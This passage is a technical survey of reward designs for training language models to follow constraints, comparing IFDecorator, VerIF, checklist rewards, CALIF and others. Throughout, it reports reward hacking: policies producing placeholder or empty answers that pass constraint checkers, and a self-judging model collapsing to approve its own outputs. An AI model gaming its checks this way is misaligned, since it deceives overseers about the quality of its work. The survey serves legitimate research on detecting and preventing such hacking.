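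Suppose a response meets four of five constraints, the stronger model's answer meets three, and both reasoning scores are 0.8. The reward is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16 = 1.16. Meeting the fifth constraint would add 0.4, because each constraint counts twice above the stronger model's score. If the stronger model had met all five, the middle term would always be 0. The reasoning term is at most 0.2, the value of one constraint out of five before doubling.

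Yang and colleagues tested the two extra terms separately on five benchmarks of complex instructions. The table shows the average of the main scores from the five benchmarks. All the models had the same fine-tuning.

| Reward | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* only | 59.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |
| *R* and the reasoning term | 60.7 | 66.2 | 71.2 |
| *R* and the comparison with a stronger model | 60.6 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
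| All three terms | 61.0 | 66.7 | 72.8 |

Together, the extra terms added between 1.1 and 2.0 points. The whole procedure raised the 8B model's average by 9.3 points, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning and the basic constraint reward. On SysBench, though, the 4B model did slightly worse with all three terms than with *R* alone.

Neither extra term measures how well a response answers a general request. The comparison with a stronger model uses the same constraint and rubric scores as *R*, so it increases the reward for compliance but can't detect a response that lacks substance. The reasoning term scores the reasoning trace, not the answer. It may discourage a model from guessing at constraints, but a model could reason carefully about how many paragraphs to write and still write useless ones.

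Only 0.2 of the 1.0 points in the correctness score depend on avoiding obvious factual errors and staying with the prompt. The score also gives 0.2 for restating and analysing the prompt, 0.2 for checking the result and 0.4 for more detailed elaboration. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 judgments and found the reasoning scores reasonable 90% of the time. But a policy could gain some points by writing longer reasoning, whether or not it helped.

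### The recipes compared

The first two results in the table below compare each model before and after training with the combined reward. The RewardAgent result compares the combined reward with ArmoRM alone on the model's own responses, and the ImpRIF result compares all three terms with *R* alone.

| Recipe | Formula | Quality signal | Weights | Measured trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold bonus, Tülu 3 8B | *V* + 1 or *V* − 0.5 if *V* is above 0, otherwise *V* | 8B reward model | +1 above a score of 7, −0.5 at or below it | IFEval +5.0, IFBench +4.5, AlpacaEval 2 −1.9 |
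| Gate, Nemotron-Cascade 8B thinking | 1 + sigmoid(*z*) if all constraints pass, otherwise 0 | 72B reward model, standardized within the group | 1 for a pass, a bonus between 0 and 1 for quality | IFEval +37.8, IFBench +18.2, Arena-Hard −3.6 |
| Weighted sum, RewardAgent with DPO | Reward-model score + factuality + fraction of constraints satisfied | ArmoRM and a factuality check | 1.0 for each term | IFEval +5.5, MT-Bench +0.1 |
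| Sum of three terms, ImpRIF | *R* + surplus over a stronger model + reasoning score | Judge's scores for reasoning, and rubric items in longer conversations | 1, 1 and 0.2 | +1.1 to +2.0 on average over five instruction benchmarks; no separate test of answer quality |

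## Requiring a judge to confirm that the request was answered

A bare list of ingredients that meets the word limit still earns some reward under the threshold bonus, the gate and the weighted sum. *IFDecorator*, which a group led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in August 2025, gives the list no reward, because a judge must confirm that a response does what the prompt asked for, even if it passes every constraint check. Other methods combine a judge's verdicts with the results of program checks, so a response that fails one can still earn credit for the other.

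### Three kinds of check joined by AND

*IFDecorator* gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes all of the following checks, and otherwise 0:

1. Scripts test the constraints that a program can check, such as length and format.
2. For each constraint that a program can't check, such as tone, an LLM judge works through a short list of yes-or-no questions. Its instructions are to consider that constraint alone.
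3. A separate step called IntentCheck gives the judge the prompt without its strict constraints and asks whether the response fulfils the prompt's purpose.

Suppose a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. The script checks for text between paired brackets, so a model can pass by returning the bare placeholder `<<title>>`. The IntentCheck judge should answer no, because the response contains no actual title for the blog post.

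In IntentCheck, the judge checks whether the response answers the request and whether it has gaps in logic, contradictions or safety problems. The verdict is no if the response fails any of these checks. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge.

### Trip wires and the hacking that remained

To measure reward hacking, the developers wrote trap instructions, which they call trip wires. Each is a prompt designed to elicit a shortcut, paired with a list of text patterns that would reveal it. The patterns cover copied placeholders, dummy list entries, trivial repetition such as "p p p", and section markers copied without real content. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions for which the response matches at least one pattern.

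The trip wires never affect the reward. If they did, the model could learn to avoid the listed patterns and find other shortcuts, and the hack rate would no longer measure anything useful.

IntentCheck roughly halved the measured hack rate, from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came from scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Without IntentCheck, the rate stayed high even with a KL penalty. A 7B judge reduced hacking almost as much as the 32B judge.

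A 7B model trained without IntentCheck produced one of the published hacks. The prompt asked whether a review of a closed restaurant was positive or negative, and required capital letters, at least two italicized parts and fewer than three uses of the letter y. The model wrote "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY".

The hack rate counts only shortcuts that the developers anticipated. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments, a checker-trained model gave the one-word answer "config", which would probably match none of the four kinds of pattern. The true rate of literal compliance could therefore be higher than 7.60%.

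The next table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every constraint, and its average score on 12 general benchmarks.

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | General average before | General average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 80.2 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5 | 87.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 |

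The general average hardly moved, but most of its 12 benchmarks check only whether the final answer is correct. On WildBench, which uses real user requests, the 7B model rose from 18.3 to 30.7 and the 32B model from 25.7 to 35.3. But Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also graded that test, so the gain may partly reflect what this judge scores highly.

GPT-4o graded the open-ended questions in FollowBench, which makes that test more independent. The 7B model's average rose from 52.0 to 56.1, but its score on content constraints fell from 57.6 to 48.8. The 32B model's content score rose slightly, from 69.6 to 71.2.

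### VerIF: programs for hard constraints, a reasoning model for soft ones

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2025), from the group behind RewardAgent, proposes a different way to combine programs and a judge. It divides the constraints into hard ones (length, format and keywords) and soft ones (everything else, mainly content and style). Generated Python code returns 1 if the response meets all the hard constraints, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B returns 1 if it meets all the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two results.

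Averaging the two scores gives half the reward to a response that passes only one of them. Suppose the tiramisu prompt also has a soft constraint, "explain each step". The 150-word recipe earns 1, the bare list and the overlong recipe each earn 0.5, and the 230-word history earns 0. The GRPO advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training neither encourages nor discourages the two flawed responses.

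VerIF does not separately check whether a response answers the request. Instead, soft constraints, which make up 77.7% of the constraints in the training data, protect against empty answers. Peng and colleagues produced them by having a language model describe conditions that each existing answer already met. A prompt built this way has at least one answer that satisfies both the request and the constraints, unlike the IFBench prompts that forbid an answer.

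The experiments started from the fine-tuned version of the 8B Tülu 3 model, before any preference training, and compared several ways of checking the constraints during training. Multi-IF tests models on conversations with several turns, and the score is for the third turn. CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
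| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

Removing the judge lowered the IFEval score by 9.8 points and the CFBench score by 13, leaving the model worse on CFBench than before training. The IFEval drop is surprising because a program can check every constraint in that benchmark. It may be because the average training prompt has about six constraints but only one or two that code can check, so code alone gives the model little to learn from. Removing the code checks lowered the IFEval score by 8.3 points but slightly raised the CFBench score.

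The full method also raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. The released Tülu 3, which started from the same point but went through preference training, scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. The score of a second model, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, fell slightly from 16.6 to 15.5. Peng and colleagues don't report AlpacaEval 2 for the run without the judge, so the judge's contribution to answer quality is unknown.

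The judge also has to be good. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B, which is larger but doesn't reason at length, lowered the IFEval score to 76.9. But QwQ-32B is slow. Scoring 512 responses with it took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of each training step. A 7B judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on one GPU, and the model trained with that judge scored 80.0 on IFEval.

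### Turning the whole prompt into a checklist

A judge can also assess the request and the constraints together, as items on one list. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), published in July, generates a checklist for each prompt by sampling responses of varying quality and asking a model to list the ways they could fail. Each item has an importance weight from 0 to 100. The scoring has three steps:

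1. Qwen2.5-72B rates the response on each item from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such ratings.
2. If a program can check the item, its result (0 or 100) is averaged with the judge's rating.
3. The total is the average over all items, weighted by importance.

The developers used these totals to choose preference pairs for DPO. In early experiments, some models learned to write an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The developers then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, for whether the response directly addresses the request and suits its context.

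This item increases the penalty for ignoring the request, but it can't veto a response. Suppose the tiramisu checklist has three equally weighted items: the word limit, a usable set of instructions, and the added item. If the bare list scores 95, 20 and 40, it averages 52. If the overlong recipe scores 20, 95 and 95, it averages 70. The recipe scores higher even though it breaks the only checkable constraint.

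The experiment also compared checklists with two reward models as the source of pairs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval 2 scores include the length correction.

| Pairs chosen by | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting model) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
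| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |

Checklists were the only source that did not lower any of these scores, though they barely improved the IFEval score under strict scoring. Training with the Skywork reward model improved general answers more but made the trained model worse at following constraints.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) replaces constraint-checking programs with checklists for online reinforcement learning. A language model answers yes or no for each item, and the reward is the fraction of yes answers. This raised the IFEval score of Command R7B, Cohere's 7B model, from 73.9 to 84.2 with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0 with GPT-OSS-120B. Training on exact program checks instead gave a score of 88.9.

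They also tried asking the judge for a single verdict on the whole response. This gave 80.8 with the 20B judge, 3.4 points less than the checklist, and 85.6 with the 120B judge, slightly more than the checklist. Splitting the question into a checklist therefore seems to help mainly when the judge is weak.

The measured error rates show both the benefit and the cost. When the 20B judge assessed constraints one at a time, it approved 87.3% of those that the response met and 28.3% of those that it broke. Averaging several verdicts evens out some of these mistakes, provided that they are not all made for the same reason. But the average also gives partial credit. A response that meets four of five items receives an expected reward of

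(4 × 0.873 + 0.283) / 5 = 0.76

while a strict and accurate check would give it 0. If the fifth item is "does the response answer the request?", an empty response can earn three quarters of the reward. Dash and colleagues tested constraint-following and mathematics but not the quality of constrained answers, so their results don't show whether this happened.

They warn mainly about a model that judges itself. When the same model was both policy and judge, and training updated both roles together, it could raise its reward by approving more of its own responses. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps, which they call always-yes collapse. To counter this, they gave the judge labelled examples and penalised yes verdicts on responses that had failed the checklist overall. The best score with these changes was 77.0, well below the scores of runs with a separate judge.

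### Whether a yes-or-no check avoids the trade-off

*IFDecorator* argues that adding a reward model's score, as Pyatkin and colleagues do, only trades constraint-following against general performance, and it makes the same objection to early stopping. This fits the Tülu 3 results, where the run with the threshold bonus kept more answer quality than the checker-only run but gained far less on IFBench. The Skywork result also suggests that a reward model can make a policy worse at following constraints, though that run used the reward model alone. RewardAgent is a counterexample, since its combined reward beat ArmoRM on both constraint-following and judged quality when the pairs came from the model's own responses.

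*IFDecorator* doesn't include a run with a reward model, so it doesn't test the claim directly. A run without IntentCheck, apparently on the same 7B model, scored higher on IFEval than the full method (90.0 versus 83.7). Some of that difference must have come from empty responses that passed the scripts, and losing those points doesn't hurt users. But the stricter reward may also have made the model slower to learn real compliance, and the IFEval scores can't separate the two effects.

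The disagreement is partly about how to combine the scores, rather than whether quality should be a numeric score or a yes-or-no verdict. A developer could turn a reward model's score into a yes or no by setting a cut-off and giving no reward below it. Pyatkin and colleagues' rule has a cut-off, but it still rewards poor responses that pass the checker.

### What a strict AND costs

Every added condition makes rewarded responses rarer. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) points out that a weak model may struggle to produce any response that meets every condition. *IFDecorator* relies on prompt selection to avoid this problem. Its developers sampled eight responses to each prompt from the 32B model and kept the prompt only if one to four of them passed. They kept 7,324 prompts and discarded 10,772 for which no response passed. Without this filter, the 7B model's IFEval score dropped from 83.7 to 79.1.

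Even the selected prompts produce many groups in which no response earns a reward. Training sampled five responses per prompt, and all five fail 51% of the time when the pass rate is one in eight.

Hints are another way to get more passing responses. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) put rubric criteria into the prompt while the model generates its responses. In a group of four, the first response would get all the criteria, the second two thirds, the third one third and the last none. The hints fade out as training goes on. They used this with a graded reward, but it could also help a model find its first responses that pass every check in an AND.

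Sparse rewards sometimes work better, however. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), an all-or-nothing reward led to an average score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

Requiring the judge's approval as well as the checkers' also lets the judge block the reward on its own, so its mistakes matter more. When GPT-OSS-20B gave single verdicts in Dash and colleagues' tests, it approved only 47.7% of the responses that met every constraint, and 33.8% of those that broke at least one. Some of the rejections were justified. For example, a judge might reject a list of science fiction books because it considers *1984* political fiction, a problem no constraint checker would detect. But a judge this strict would withhold the reward from more than half of the responses that met every constraint.

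Wrong approvals can do more damage. If the only rewarded response in a group is an empty one that the judge approved by mistake, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a perfect answer, so responses that exploit even a rare mistake by the judge can become common. This may be one reason hacking persisted with IntentCheck.

The third drawback is that training doesn't reward improving an answer that is already adequate. If the judge approves two recipes that a graded scale would rate 7 and 9, both receive a reward of 1. The gap on AlpacaEval 2 between VerIF's model and the preference-trained Tülu 3 is consistent with this, although the two models also trained on different data.

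A yes-or-no check scores all passing responses the same, so it doesn't reward a model for adding length or flattery once an answer passes. A graded score keeps rewarding whatever raises it, including such additions, long after the answer is good enough. The yes-or-no check suits a developer who mainly wants to stop a model from abandoning requests and who relies on earlier preference training for other aspects of quality.

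Two designs from 2026 withhold reward when a response fails essential criteria and grade the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a collapse in answer quality to rubrics that give a fixed reward per criterion, which lets a policy meet the easy criteria and skip the important one. It groups related criteria and gives a group's full weight only if the response meets all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential. The reward is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or below full marks on two or more of them. Otherwise, it is the weighted sum of all the scores.

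If "is a usable recipe" and "is under 200 words" are the essential criteria, a bare list that scores 0.3 on the first would receive no reward. Two recipes that pass both could still receive different rewards, for instance if only one explains how long to chill the dessert. The graded criteria therefore reward the model for improving an adequate recipe, but they also give it more ways to raise the judge's score without writing a better one.

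## Rewarding constraints and quality in separate stages or on separate prompts

All the designs so far score each response for both constraints and quality. Several large developers instead give each response only one kind of reward. Checkers supply the whole reward on prompts with constraints, and a reward model or judge supplies it on ordinary requests. The developers then balance constraints against quality by choosing the order of the training stages or the mix of prompts.

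### Constraints first in Nemotron-Cascade 2

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe the successor to NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models, released in March 2026. The new model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. After fine-tuning on example answers, it went through these stages:

1. constraint training with checkers alone (about 180 steps)
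2. a mix of science questions, tool calling and structured output (about 70 steps)
3. distillation, in which the model learns from other versions of itself (40 to 50 steps)
4. preference training with a reward model (about 30 steps)
5. training on long documents, competitive programming and software engineering

The first stage used no reward model or KL penalty. Each step used 128 prompts with 16 responses each, and the team filtered out groups whose responses all received the same reward. Long training runs made the model use more tokens than the constraints required, so a response that reached the length limit before finishing received no reward. At the end of the stage, the model scored 83.13% on IFBench.

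Yang, Liu and colleagues give two reasons for starting with constraints. Constraint training can lower Arena-Hard scores, but their later preference training hardly affects constraint-following, so later stages can restore response quality without undoing the gains. Early constraint training also produces a model that can serve as a teacher during distillation.

In the distillation stage, the model being trained (the student) writes a response, and a teacher chosen for that kind of prompt assigns a probability to each token. The token's advantage is

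log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is log 2 = 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the advantage is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. Each token therefore gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO uses one advantage for the whole response.

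The mathematics teacher was the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The preference teacher was the same model after preference training alone. The third teacher was a version saved after the constraint and mixed stages.

Yang, Liu and colleagues report only some of the intermediate scores. Arena-Hard v2 is a newer version of Arena-Hard with a separate creative-writing part, so its scores aren't comparable with the first Nemotron-Cascade's. Nemotron 3 Nano is another NVIDIA model trained from the same base.

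| Model or stage | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After constraint training | 83.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Start of the distillation test | not reported | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| After 52 steps of distillation | not reported | 85.5 | 71.0 |
| Finished model | 82.9 | 88.2 | 78.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.5 | 72.1 | 63.2 |

The finished model's IFBench score is within a quarter of a point of its score after constraint training, which is less than one prompt out of 300. The later stages may have lowered the score by slightly more than this, because the mixed stage had raised it again.

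Distillation clearly improved general answers. Preference training from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing, but this comparison doesn't count the training of the preference teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues also don't say which checkpoint they started from, so we can't tell from the low creative-writing score of 40.6 how much harm constraint training had done.

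They say that leaving the reward model out of the first stage saved computation, but they don't say how much, so this is a rough estimate from the published settings. Their reward model compares every pair of responses to a prompt, which is 120 pairs for 16 responses. Using it for the first stage's 180 steps of 128 prompts would have required about 2.8 million comparisons, six times as many as in the preference stage. A reward model that scores each response once would have needed about 370,000 scores.

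### Why the order reversed

The first Nemotron-Cascade put preference training before constraint training. Wang, Lee and colleagues chose this order because preference training made responses less wordy and repetitive, which helped the model finish its reasoning within the length limit. They tried the reverse order for their unified model and got "much worse results", but give no figures.

A likely explanation is that their preference training lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points, which constraint training could then repair. If preference training had come second, it would probably have erased much of the gain from constraint training.

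Wang, Lee and colleagues suggested that a large generative reward model might solve the problem by taking strict constraints into account. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. The successor uses one with 235 billion parameters, which discusses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. But the preference stage also changed in other ways:

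| | First Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 72B, one score per response | 235B, compares pairs in writing |
| Steps of preference training | about 800 | about 30 |
| Responses per step | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.03 |
| Preceding stage | fine-tuning | distillation |

The new preference stage used about a thirteenth as many responses, and a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. The model had already acquired much of the preference teacher's knowledge through distillation, so it had less left to learn. These changes might have protected constraint-following even with the old reward model, and no experiment separates their effects.

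The new reward model also wasn't enough by itself. When the team ran preference training both with and without a reasoning trace, as they had for the first unified model, constraint-following fell so far that the model couldn't fully regain what it had learned. They therefore used the reasoning trace in all preference training.

Yang, Liu and colleagues attribute the new order to better fine-tuning data and more complex reinforcement learning tasks, which changed how the model behaved. They argue that no order is best for every model, and that developers should look for the one in which the stages interfere least with each other. In practice, developers need to find out which losses in performance a later stage can repair.

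The successor's team also accepted a risk the first team had tried to avoid, which was that a model using a reasoning trace would more often write poor responses that the checker rewarded. They always used a trace in constraint training because it gave higher scores on IFBench and similar tests.

### Mixing both kinds of prompt in one run

*Olmo 3* describes the other approach, in which a single run includes some prompts rewarded for meeting constraints and others rewarded for quality. The Think models write a reasoning trace, unlike the Instruct models.

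| Kind of prompt | Number for Think | Number for Instruct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 30,186 | 38,000 | 1 if every constraint passes, otherwise 0 |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | judge's score between 0 and 1 |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 64,000 | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | based on test cases passed |

The judge, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with a reference answer for some chat prompts and scores the response alone for others. The team put slightly more weight on mathematics and constraints because these had seemed most effective in trial runs. Full comparisons of different mixes would have cost too much.

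The balance between constraints and quality can depend on how much rewards vary within each group of responses, as well as on the number of prompts of each kind. OLMo 3's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses to a constraint prompt pass, while the judge scores four responses to a chat prompt at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 on the constraint prompt, but at most 0.1 on the chat prompt. Standard GRPO would give advantages of the same typical size on both prompts.

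The OLMo 3 team replaces groups in which every response gets the same reward, as in *DAPO*. This filtering raises the share of chat prompts as the model gets better at meeting constraints. At a 90% pass rate, all responses get the same reward in 43% of constraint groups of eight, while judges' scores should tie less often. If a developer sampled equal numbers of constraint and chat prompts and no chat group tied, chat prompts would make up 64% of the groups that remained.

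The team trained the fine-tuned 7B Think model on constraint prompts alone and on the full mix. Training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on the mix reached similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high. *Olmo 3* attributes the difference to the judge's reward on chat prompts. This is plausible, but the mix also contained mathematics and code, and the team doesn't report a run that left out only the chat prompts.

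Training on the mix also produced lower rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, without lowering benchmark scores. The team suggests that mixing reduces reward hacking. Another possible reason is that a mixed run makes fewer updates on each domain, so the reward there has less time to rise, with or without hacking.

The finished models don't all show the same benefit. This table compares each model after DPO and after the mixed reinforcement learning that followed.

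| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 75.9 → 88.2 | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 82.0 → 85.6 | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.3 → 88.8 | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The Think model improved on all three tests. The 32B Instruct model lost almost ten points on AlpacaEval 2, even though its training mix had a larger share of chat prompts (29%, compared with 20% for Think). Constraint training may not be the main cause, since the same run also raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9. Still, adding chat prompts was not enough to preserve the quality of ordinary answers.

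### Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a February report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar division for a model with 196 billion parameters. Programs check instruction following, logic and code. StepFun expanded the Allen Institute's open-source constraint checkers and added several constraints that occur in real use.

For open-ended requests, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is the estimated probability that the response wins. The model lowers the scores of overly long responses, and responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language receive no reward. These safeguards apply to open-ended requests, so a constrained response with an invented citation could still receive the full score from the checker.

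In each round, StepFun sampled 512 preference prompts with 8 responses each and 256 reasoning prompts with 16 responses each, so each type contributed 4,096 responses. The report attributes improvements on mathematics, programming and reasoning tests to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, but these results don't show how well dividing the prompts this way works for constrained answers.

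StepFun also trained separate expert models for different domains and fine-tuned a single model on their responses. Before fine-tuning, it removed responses with unwanted patterns such as mixed languages or excessive reasoning. A developer could use the same step to remove empty responses that pass the constraint checks. They would then need to run a judge only once, instead of throughout training.

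*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) separates the rewards further. DeepSeek trained specialist models for different domains, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then distilled more than ten of them into one model. This replaced a joint stage of reinforcement learning, which the paper says often lowers performance. At each position, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses only the probability of the token that the student generated. This takes less compute, but according to *DeepSeek-V4*, it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

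Distillation can copy a teacher's faults along with its skills. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the teacher for constraint prompts appears to be the version trained only with checkers. If that teacher tends to answer the tiramisu prompt with one sentence, the student learns to do the same, while the preference teacher improves the student's answers only to other prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply of five bare numbers shows that a distilled model can produce this kind of response, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

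### Whether good answers carry over to constraint prompts

The weakness of separate rewards is that the model gets no reward for answer quality on constraint prompts. The developer has to hope that a model that has learned to write good recipes without a word limit will also write good ones under a limit.

But the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because the constraint is in the text. It could learn to write a full recipe for "Write a recipe for tiramisu" and one empty sentence when the prompt adds "Use under 200 words". Both responses would earn full reward, so the rewards don't rule this out.

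On hard constraints, the checker also pushes the model towards empty responses. Suppose a prompt forbids repeating any word, and the model writes an empty response 10% of the time and a proper answer 90% of the time. If the empty responses pass 90% of the time and the proper ones 30%, the overall pass rate is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.48. With large groups, the average advantages under standard GRPO are:

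- empty responses: (0.9 − 0.36) / 0.48 = +1.13
- proper answers: (0.3 − 0.36) / 0.48 = −0.13

Training on this prompt makes empty responses more common, and only training on other prompts can correct this, indirectly. If both kinds of response passed equally often, as they might with a generous word limit, their average advantages would both be 0 and the checker would not favour either. Carry-over from other prompts is therefore most likely to be enough when the constraints are easy.

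Good evidence shows that habits can spread between chat prompts and constraint prompts. In OLMo 3, a training run on constraints alone made answers to ordinary requests worse. The unified model from the first Nemotron-Cascade was trained on constraints only in responses without a reasoning trace, but it also followed them better in responses with one. Good writing habits might spread from chat prompts to constraint prompts in the same way.

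However, most of the favourable results don't test this. They come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, which measure the kind of answers that the judge or reward model rewarded directly. A high score shows that constraint training hasn't made those answers worse, or that a later stage has restored their quality.

IFBench gains don't carry over fully even to other kinds of instruction-following. The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 12.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-35B on IFBench but 14.7 points lower on Multi-Challenge, which tests whether models keep track of instructions and earlier details in long conversations. The two models have different base models, so the training order may not explain the gap. Nemotron-Cascade 2 beat Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same base model, by 6.8 points on Multi-Challenge.

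Yoon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on constrained answers. They found that response quality dropped in all three OLMo 3 pairs even though the training mix included chat prompts, so the judge's reward on those prompts did not fully prevent a loss of quality on constrained ones. The drop might have been larger without the chat prompts, but nobody has published the same measurement for a run that left them out.

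## Using the model's own likelihoods in place of a judge

When developers reward constraints and quality on separate prompts, the model gets no reward for satisfying both at once, such as by writing a good recipe in under 200 words. A judge could supply that reward, but it adds another model to the training run. Yoon and colleagues instead use the reference policy, which most GRPO runs already keep in memory for the KL penalty. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), gives a response a small bonus if the reference policy's probabilities for it resemble those for an ordinary answer to the request.

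### What a checker leaves out of Bayes' rule

Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraint and *y* a response. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the response when the prompt includes the constraint:

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the response meets the constraint. For a word limit, this is 1 or 0, and a checker can calculate it. The second factor is the probability of the response given the request alone, which checker-only training ignores.

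The formula works like a filter. The model answers "Write a recipe for tiramisu" many times with no word limit, and the checker discards every answer over 200 words. Most of the remaining answers are short recipes, because the model rarely answers with one empty sentence when it isn't given a limit.

A language model can calculate the second factor for any text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks with every token. Suppose a 200-token recipe has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, and a 13-token sentence has an average of −2.4. The totals are −240 and about −31, so the sentence is far more probable than that particular recipe, and recipes dominate the filter only because there are so many of them. Choosing the single most probable response can therefore favour an empty one. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) note in *On the probability-quality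 paradox in language generation* that the most probable output of a translation model is often no text at all.

Yoon and colleagues use the average per token instead. For a response of *T* tokens,

ℓ(*y*) = (1/*T*) × the sum of log π_ref(*y*ₜ | *x*, earlier tokens)

where π_ref is the reference policy. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 give (−0.69 − 2.30) / 2 = −1.50. Averaging removes the automatic advantage of short responses, but it also means that the method no longer follows strictly from Bayes' rule.

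### Two bounds from the reference policy

CALIF prepares each training prompt in two steps:

1. The reference policy writes one response to the request with the constraint and another to the request alone.
2. The reference policy then scores both by average log-likelihood, with only the request in the prompt. The first score, ℓ₀, becomes the lower bound, and the second, ℓ₁, becomes the upper bound.

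The lower bound represents how closely the model kept to the request under the constraint before training. The upper bound represents its natural answer. If *V* is the fraction of constraints that a new response satisfies and ℓ is its average log-likelihood, the reward is:

- *V* if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- *V* + 0.1 if ℓ is between the bounds and *V* is above 0
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

Suppose the bounds for the tiramisu prompt are −1.6 and −1.0. The table applies the reward to four responses with made-up likelihoods.

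| Response | *V* | ℓ | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150-word recipe | 1 | −1.2 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Nine-word sentence | 1 | −2.4 | 1 | +0.90 |
| "Layer the ladyfingers", 60 times | 1 | −0.2 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 240-word recipe | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | −1.00 |

The nine-word sentence has a low likelihood because the reference policy would hardly ever end a response there, but its reward is still almost as high as the good recipe's. The bonus matters more when all the responses in a group satisfy the same share of constraints, because GRPO then magnifies it.

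The training prompts have at most five constraints, so each is worth at least 0.2, and a bonus of 0.1 can't make up for breaking one.

Since each bound comes from a single sample, ℓ₀ sometimes exceeds ℓ₁. When it does, CALIF gives no bonus. Responses up to ℓ₁ receive *V*, and those above it receive 0.

The method adds little computation. It calculates the bounds before training and needs at most one extra pass of the reference policy over each finished response, whereas a judge must generate a verdict. If the model writes a reasoning trace, only the final answer counts towards the likelihood.

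### Results in the five settings

Yoon and colleagues trained the same models with CALIF and with checkers alone, using matched settings. These are the IFBench averages over the five settings:

| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

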